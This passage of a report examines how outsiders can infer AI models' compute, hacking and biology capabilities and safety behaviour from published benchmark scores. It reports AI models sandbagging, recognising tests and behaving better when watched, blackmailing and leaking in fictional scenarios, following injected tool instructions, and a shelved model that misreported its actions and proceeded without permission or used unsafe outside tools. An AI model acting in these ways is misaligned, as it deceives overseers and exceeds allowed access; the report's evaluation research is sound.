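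Knowing the developer removes only part of the uncertainty. Even after controlling for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to perform as well as one at the 90th percentile. If the spread is symmetric on a log scale, an outsider whose best estimate was 10²⁵ FLOP would have an 80% range of roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The uncertainty is greater for the leading closed developers, because their compute figures are often third-party estimates. The standard error of OpenAI's effect is nearly as large as the effect itself, so the data don't show whether OpenAI was any more efficient than small developers. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most speculative figures and found the same overall pattern.

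The inference is easier for the best models. Compute accounted for 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model in the later part of the data. Its estimated training compute was about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 400 times the EU threshold, so it would still exceed the threshold even if the estimate were 40 times too high.

Less capable models are harder to classify, and the score that corresponds to 10²⁵ operations keeps changing. The compute that major developers needed to score a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 over the period. A developer may therefore be able to train a model below the threshold that matches an older model above it. The presumption wouldn't apply to the new model, but the Commission could still classify it based on its capabilities if they matched those of the most advanced models at the time.

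## Inferring dangerous capabilities from general scores

A model's legal status in the EU depends on its overall capability, but the harms that worry regulators come from particular skills, such as exploiting software flaws or giving expert advice on laboratory work with viruses. When a developer publishes no tests of those skills, an outsider may try to infer them from general scores. The argument goes like this:

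1. Scores on general tests rise and fall together from model to model.
2. Scores on tests of biological and hacking skill rise and fall with them.
3. So a model that leads on general tests probably leads on tests of dangerous skills.
4. A model that leads on those tests could probably do more harm.

Factor studies give good evidence that general scores correlate with each other. It is less certain that dangerous skills correlate with these scores strongly enough to rank the leading models, or that a higher test score means more harm in practice.

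### How closely risky skills follow general scores

Outsiders have most often tried to predict METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given success rate. Ho and colleagues predicted it from their general index, which explained 75% of the variance in test data, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. Some benchmarks did better, but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so this may be luck.

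A closer fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and several people used general scores to predict its time horizon at a 50% success rate. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line to data from 14 reasoning models. The line explained 98% of the variance and predicted about 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Epoch AI's general index. Its line explained over 99% of the variance and predicted 40 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two* predicted 87 hours.

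METR then tested an early version of the model and found a horizon above 16 hours, too long for its tasks to measure accurately. At an 80% success rate the horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, compared with the 5.5 hours forecast from Anthropic's index. The forecaster's follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, notes that the index value belonged to a later version of the model, which may explain the difference. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the index. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so an index five points too high would roughly double the forecast.

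The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. General scores rose too, but the wide range of release dates exaggerates how closely the models' VCT rankings match their general rankings.

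Results for OpenAI's recent models suggest that the order can differ. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, evaluated a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model had the highest VCT score of any SecureBio had tested, but on World Class Bio, a test of very rare expert knowledge, it scored 53.2%, below the older GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.4 (57.2%). The older models' scores exclude the questions they refused, about 16% of the total, which may have raised those scores. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of its results with a biology index built by the same method as the ECI. A researcher could use the index to measure how closely biology scores follow general ones among models released at about the same time.

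### The GPT-5.4 Pro prediction

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for difficult tasks. It published some capability scores for Pro, but its system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* (2026). They compared Pro with its two main rivals on the five tests where they had scores for all three models.

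| Test | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

They predicted from these scores that Pro would also lead on the VCT and on ABC-Bench, which tests agents on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

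The table is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Pro leads Gemini by only a fifth of one question on GPQA Diamond, and Gemini is ahead on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. These two tests are the most like the VCT because they depend on scientific knowledge rather than web searches. Pro leads clearly only on abstract puzzles and on tests with tools, for which the developers' harnesses differ.

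SecureBio's April results add to the doubt. The pre-release GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. The earlier OpenAI models SecureBio had tested were therefore behind Gemini on this measure, although it is unclear whether they included GPT-5.4 Pro.

After readers commented, Mahajan and the co-author wrote in a correction that Pro was probably the same model as Thinking, with software around it that spends more computation on each question. One commenter understood the software to produce several lines of reasoning and select the best. OpenAI had also released Pro versions without their own system cards since o3-pro in 2025, apparently because it considered tests of the underlying model sufficient. It had made an exception for GPT-5, testing the Pro version on biology because extra computation might raise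 scores that were already close to a risk threshold.

If the correction is right, Thinking's system card provides evidence about Pro, but it is still unclear how much Pro's extra computation adds. It can add a lot. On World Class Bio, SecureBio measured 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 56.2% for the ordinary GPT-5.2, though the margin of error on Pro's score was 3.8 points.

Running the VCT and ABC-Bench on Thinking, Pro and Gemini with the same harness would have shown directly whether Pro led and how much of its score came from the extra computation. Mahajan and the co-author proposed that a team of one to three people do this whenever a major model comes out without a substantial system card. The main obstacle is cost. They first noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 to run one biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro.

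Knowing which model leads may also matter less than it did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares models on a related test about dangerous human pathogens. All of them beat the human experts, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the missed jump in hacking skill

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

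An outsider would probably not have predicted this from the model's general scores. *How good is Mythos?* appeared a month before Epoch AI's analysis and used only public numbers to estimate how far ahead of trend the model was. The first four rows below come from that article and the last from Epoch AI.

| Evidence | Months ahead of trend | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| General index, from public scores | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
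| The same with more benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's own general index, compared only with earlier Anthropic models | 5 to 7 | – |
| Cybersecurity tests available in May | 0.75 | 90th percentile: 2.6 |
| Cybersecurity tests available in June | 7 | 3 to 13 |

Anthropic's index showed a large jump for Mythos Preview, but it compared the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, which had trailed the best rivals on some tests. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.0, 82.7% to 82.0%.

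Someone who knew Anthropic's record might have guessed part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude do better at software engineering than their general index implies. Writing exploits is a form of programming, and Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro. These were reasons to expect better hacking than the general index suggested, but not a seven-month lead.

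The cybersecurity tests available in May also failed to show the jump, for two reasons. First, some testers had used an early version of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the version that Anthropic's partners received and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the early version. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. Second, several of the tests were nearly saturated. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and the gap between them became clear only when harder tests such as ExploitBench appeared.

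"Hacking skill" also includes at least two abilities, discovering flaws in source code and exploiting them. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for the first. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws but that its advantage in finding them was unclear.

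### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Completing a difficult task shows that a model can do it, unless the model was lucky or had memorised the answer, but failing shows only that it didn't succeed under the conditions of that test. A score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do, but for dangerous skills the upper bound matters more.

The amount of computation a model can use is one reason for the gap. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its standard hacking tests so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their ability. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and results were probably still improving at that point. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*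 also found that seven models performed better with more computation, improving by about the same amount each time it was multiplied by the same factor.

Another group, Lyptus Research, gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of two million tokens and found that it could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert about three hours, The Decoder reported. When Lyptus reran the failed tasks with ten million tokens, the length of task, in expert time, that the model could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Part of that increase may come from the second try, since Lyptus reran only the failures. But a determined attacker could also try again, and could spend more than Lyptus did.

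Weak elicitation, such as poor instructions or a missing tool, has a similar effect.

Refusals lower scores too. On SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Suppose a model refuses 35% and gets 70% of the rest right. If refusals count as wrong, the model scores 45.5%. If it knew the answers to all the questions it refused, its true score would be 80.5%. SecureBio's correction leaves out the refused questions, which gives 70%, but this is accurate only if those questions were as hard for the model as the others. The pre-release GPT-5.5 also sometimes declined a task and then supplied much of the answer.

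Finally, a model might do badly on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or because it has learned that high scores have consequences it would avoid. An auditor can't tell from a published score whether the model was unable to answer or deliberately did badly. Telling the two apart requires access to the model and is difficult even then.

Scores can also overstate a model's abilities when it has memorised answers. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had found that at least 16% of the problems were so badly specified that a correct solution could fail. *How good is Mythos?* takes this as a sign of memorisation. This error would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is usually less serious for a regulator than underestimating the danger.

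### Results before and after safeguards

A dangerous-capability score also depends on whether the tester removed the safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report scores both with and without safeguards. The score without them shows how much harm is possible if someone gets past the safeguards or steals the weights, and the score with them shows how much help an ordinary user can get.

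Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
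|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, but GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. Nobody could have inferred that from the knowledge scores.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 12 commercial models. It measured each model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology, its resistance to persistent attempts to get past its safeguards, and how usable its answers were when those attempts succeeded. The rank correlations between these three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, even a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.86, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. A clearer finding is that models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance.

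The two results can be very different. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes 2026 tests of two versions of the OpenAI model on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A version trained not to refuse set a record, though the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused the task outright. An outsider who saw only the second result could not tell how capable the model was. SecureBio later found that the released model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best systems refuse over 90%, so its refusals were not a complete defence.

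### From test scores to practical help

A high score without safeguards still doesn't show how much a model would help a real person. This help, usually called "uplift", is how much better someone does with the model than with other resources such as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of its kind on uplift. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. They chose the models partly for their high VCT scores and had the safety classifiers switched off. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, scored twice as high as experts on the VCT's text-only questions, according to Justen.

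Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to work on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

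So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI also got further in most of the tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, they reached the step more often than the other group did. The result is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one.

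Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the contrast with the models' test scores. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For example, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches manual techniques better.

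The trial used models from mid-2025 and included no experts, so it can't show how much current models would help a trained biologist. In its *System Card* for Mythos 5, Anthropic says it thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Hacking may be different, because an AI agent can do much of the work itself. In RAND's human-participant study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, publicly available agents let beginners complete hacking challenges that had defeated even fairly technical people using 2025 chatbots. No defenders were trying to stop the attacks, so these results also leave open how much damage a beginner could do to a well-protected system.

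## Inferring safe behaviour from safety scores

Some published tests measure what a model does rather than what it can do, such as how often it goes along with a harmful request or repeats a user's mistake. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, recommends that the EU use such tests alongside capability scores when it decides which models pose systemic risk. High capability doesn't always mean high risk, and a model with middling general scores can still have dangerous tendencies.

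Vanschoren also warns that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only one narrow behaviour or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Before relying on such a score, a regulator would need to know whether it reflects safe behaviour or just general ability, and whether a model that does well on one safety test would do well on another.

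### Safety tests that track general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tests how much safety benchmarks measure beyond general ability. It applies PCA to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The first component explains 70.8% of the variance, and each model's position on it serves as that model's capability score. The paper then calculates the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, adjusted so that higher always means safer.

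| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
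| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

GPQA appears in the table because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. About half the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance, so a typical capability benchmark correlated with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS, at 0.82, therefore tracked general ability about as closely as a typical capability benchmark did.

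A model that does well on ETHICS can recognise many moral considerations, but someone who already knew the model's general ability could have guessed most of the result. ETHICS scores have a correlation of 0.82 with general ability, which leaves only about a third of their variation unexplained (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). The score is also poor evidence that the developer worked on safety, because training a larger model would probably have raised it anyway. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents such a gain in ability as progress on safety.

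One example is BBQ, a test of social bias with two halves. Questions in the ambiguous half don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on this half had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The other half supplies the missing information and mainly tests reading comprehension. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ's designers intended this half only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a measure of safety.

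The choice of scoring rule can also turn a safety test into an ability test. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share a of the time,

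Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model has a much better (lower) score despite its worse calibration. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

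Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with ability, while scores on tests of propensity tend not to. They offer this only as a possible pattern and advise measuring the correlation for each new benchmark. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with ability.

The WMDP results fit the view that dangerous knowledge grows with general ability. However, the models ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen to Llama 3 70B, and that wide range inflates the correlations. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have changed their safety training since then, so the correlations for jailbreaks and sycophancy may no longer hold.

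### Four agent-safety tests and their different rankings

Safety tests that measure something other than ability might still agree with one another, in which case an outsider could use one to predict the rest. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined this in July 2026 for models that act as agents. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks:

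- R-Judge shows the model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each was safe.
- InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the output of a tool and checks whether the model follows them.
- AgentDojo tests much the same weakness in a simulated workplace.
- AgentHarm asks the model to carry out harmful tasks with several steps.

Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to show much. Eighteen models have results on all three of the other benchmarks. The table ranks some of these eighteen, with 1 as the safest. The R-Judge ranking uses specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls safe.

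| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |

A buyer who looked only at AgentHarm would choose Llama 3.1 8B, which came last or second to last on the other two benchmarks. The benchmarks disagree because they measure different behaviours. The particular questions in each are unlikely to explain the disagreement, since each benchmark ranked the models in nearly the same order when Wang and colleagues drew new random samples of its items. The disagreement doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, but no single score measures an agent's safety in general.

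Llama 3.1 8B's first place also shows how a lack of ability can look like good behaviour. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. A small model may do well because it can't complete the task. If its successor were equally willing but more able, the safety score would fall. On InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output for only 116 of 300 items. It scored 32% on those, but across all 300 items it would score 12% if every unusable reply counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe.

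Wang and colleagues nearly drew a wrong conclusion from a small sample. In their first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64, suggesting that models good at one tended to be bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model result is also fragile, since leaving out a single developer's models could shift it to between −0.22 and +0.39. An outsider with safety scores for half a dozen closed models should therefore expect to see patterns that aren't real.

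One pair of tests, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, did agree. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, which uses a separate set of forbidden requests, was +0.72 after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the agreement is evidence that they capture this one tendency, but weak evidence about safety more broadly. The correlation comes from 19 models by eight developers, and its 95% interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

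Statistical studies of capability scores usually find a strong general factor. Wang and colleagues looked for one in safety scores and found no factor larger than random data would produce. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. A sample of 18 models can't rule out a general safety factor, but the result gives auditors no basis for using one to fill in missing scores, the way BenchPress does for capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table offers similar evidence, since its one benchmark labelled "Safety" was the hardest to match with any other.

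General ability scores did not reliably predict safe behaviour. In the original set of 21 models, those with higher MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores did better on customer-service tasks (+0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in a set of fictional scenarios (−0.44). They were neither better nor worse at resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). After Wang and colleagues added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlations were −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. The intervals are too wide to show that either relationship really changed, or for a regulator to say whether the next, more able model is likely to behave better or worse.

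The developer's identity was a better clue than knowledge scores. Among developers with at least three models in the larger set, it accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks that remained after adjusting for knowledge scores, and for more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. These shares come from only seven developers, and skill at acting as an agent, which MMLU and GPQA Diamond don't measure, might explain part of the difference between them. Still, an outsider guessing how an untested model would behave should probably look at the same company's earlier models rather than the new model's science scores.

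### A safety score that needs no judgement

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of records that are unsafe. The formula becomes

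F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe (p = 0.527), so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

This strategy scores well on F1 because the formula does not directly count harmless records that are correctly cleared. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, but its F1 was 0.702, barely above the program's. The difference is clear in balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, which was 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.50 for the program.

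From an F1 of 0.70 alone, a reader can't tell whether a model is cautious but discriminating or flags every record as unsafe. Knowing p, the share of records that are unsafe, would at least let the reader calculate the F1 for flagging everything. If 80% of the records were unsafe, it would be 0.89. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts of each type, from which a reader can calculate any of these measures.

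The choice of measure also determines whether R-Judge looks like a test of safety or of ability. F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76 and balanced accuracy at +0.71, but specificity at only +0.16. On the first nine models, the correlation for specificity had been 0.85. An outsider could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the benchmark, depending on which measure the developer published and how many models were in the table.

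### Why propensity is harder to infer than capability

One success can be enough to show that a model has a capability, but one instance of good behaviour is much weaker evidence of a propensity to behave well, because a propensity is a rate that varies with the circumstances.

Wang and colleagues first tested jailbreaks with a single well-known template, which asks the model to play a character without rules. Half of the 22 models refused every request, but none had a perfect score when the results were averaged over three templates. In the fictional scenarios, models' rates of blackmail and of leaking information had a correlation of only 0.54, although both tests give an agent the chance to harm its employer. If scores on such similar tests are no more closely correlated than this, either score is only a rough guide to how the model will act in an ordinary office.

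Models with similar scores on science questions can also behave in opposite ways. The more knowledgeable models in the larger set avoided blackmail and leaking in anywhere from 1% to 100% of their decisions, depending on the model. Those scenarios put the models under unusual pressure, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models would blackmail or leak in normal use.

Rare failures are a further difficulty, since a short test will usually miss them. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

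(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% | 66,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

AgentHarm's public test has 44 basic tasks, and the blackmail and leaking test has 100 decisions. At 95% confidence, a model with no failures on the second test could still fail up to 3% of the time in the same scenarios. o3-mini failed once, which raises the upper bound to about 4.7%. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 decisions are too few to show that.

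The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A hundred runs of two invented scenarios measure the model's behaviour in those scenarios fairly well but reveal almost nothing about its behaviour in a third. Developers may run 30,000 trials for common types of request, but no number of trials covers a situation that nobody thought to include. Vanschoren makes this point about fixed benchmarks in general and recommends adding monitoring after release and expert red-teaming, in which people search for failures.

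A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it does, its test results will overstate how safely it behaves in use. Suppose it recognises 80% of test cases and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it classifies as real. The test will show a failure rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, which is a fifth of the true rate.

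Recognised trials also weaken the upper bound. If the model recognises a share a of the trials and they reveal nothing about its normal behaviour, only (1 − a)n trials count, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − a)n).

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure but recognised 80% of them as tests, only the other 200 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is therefore 1.5% instead of 0.3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the trials give no bound.

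An outsider would need to know the value of a to make this correction, and even the developer may not know it. As Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so counting only the cases it writes down gives too low a figure. Recognition doesn't always change what a model does, so a high rate of it doesn't prove that the safety scores are wrong. Measuring its effect requires access to the model, because a researcher has to either compare the model's behaviour in cases it recognises with its behaviour in cases it doesn't, or make the tests more realistic and see whether the results get worse.

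A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one, because a model that recognises a test has more reason to behave well than badly. But in an obviously fictional scenario, for example, a model might play the villain because the story seems to call for one.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Safety results can get worse while capability improves, as happened recently with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

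The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it also did worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

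An outsider with only the capability scores would have seen an improvement. Higher scores on long tasks might have hidden the problem, since a model that never stops to ask permission can finish more of them. Whether that happened here is unknown, but an ordinary benchmark that checks only the final result would give the same score whether or not the model stayed within its instructions.

Scores on a different safety test might not have helped either. OpenAI's September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the previous model in the series, described it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who inferred that safety was steadily improving would not have expected the next model to be less honest about its own actions. A developer can make a model better at resisting attackers while it gets worse at reporting truthfully to ordinary users.

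The public learned about the regression because OpenAI chose to explain its decision. The same overview mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, so a model could fail at that stage without outsiders hearing of it. Such unseen failures can lead outsiders to underestimate how often more able models behave worse. Suppose developers build ten new models, each more able than its predecessor, but four of them behave worse. If the developers shelve three of those four, outsiders can study only seven models, one of which got worse. They would put the rate at 14%, when it was 40% among all ten.

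## Surveys of what developers report and leave out

Outsiders usually have nothing to study when a developer shelves a model. For released models, researchers can compare the published reports and count what each one covers. Several groups have done this since 2025. They looked at different documents, from launch posts to full system cards, and at different sets of companies, so averaging their percentages would not make sense. Nearly all the models they covered date from 2025 or earlier.

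### Benchmarks in launch announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) made the widest count of benchmarks in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They read the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and recorded every benchmark named. Only 112 of the releases highlighted any, and together these named 231 different benchmarks. Of those benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release.

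Even the most common test, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common, a translated version of MMLU, appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468²) and the translated MMLU about 6%. Close rivals probably overlap more than this, because they want to be compared on the same tests.

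Some of the scatter is harmless, because the study includes models that generate images, audio or video, and a mathematics exam can't test an image generator. Only 35 of the 139 models were closed, and their benchmarks were less scattered. Of the benchmarks highlighted for closed models, 23.7% appeared in only one release, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. A reader who compares two models' "reasoning" results may therefore be comparing a score on a programming test with a score on a science exam.

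Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards, which often contain many more results. So their figures describe what developers advertise, and a test missing from an announcement may well be in the model's system card.

### Capability results and risk results

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven of the indicators concern published tests:

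| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Outside parties it hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Results showing how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

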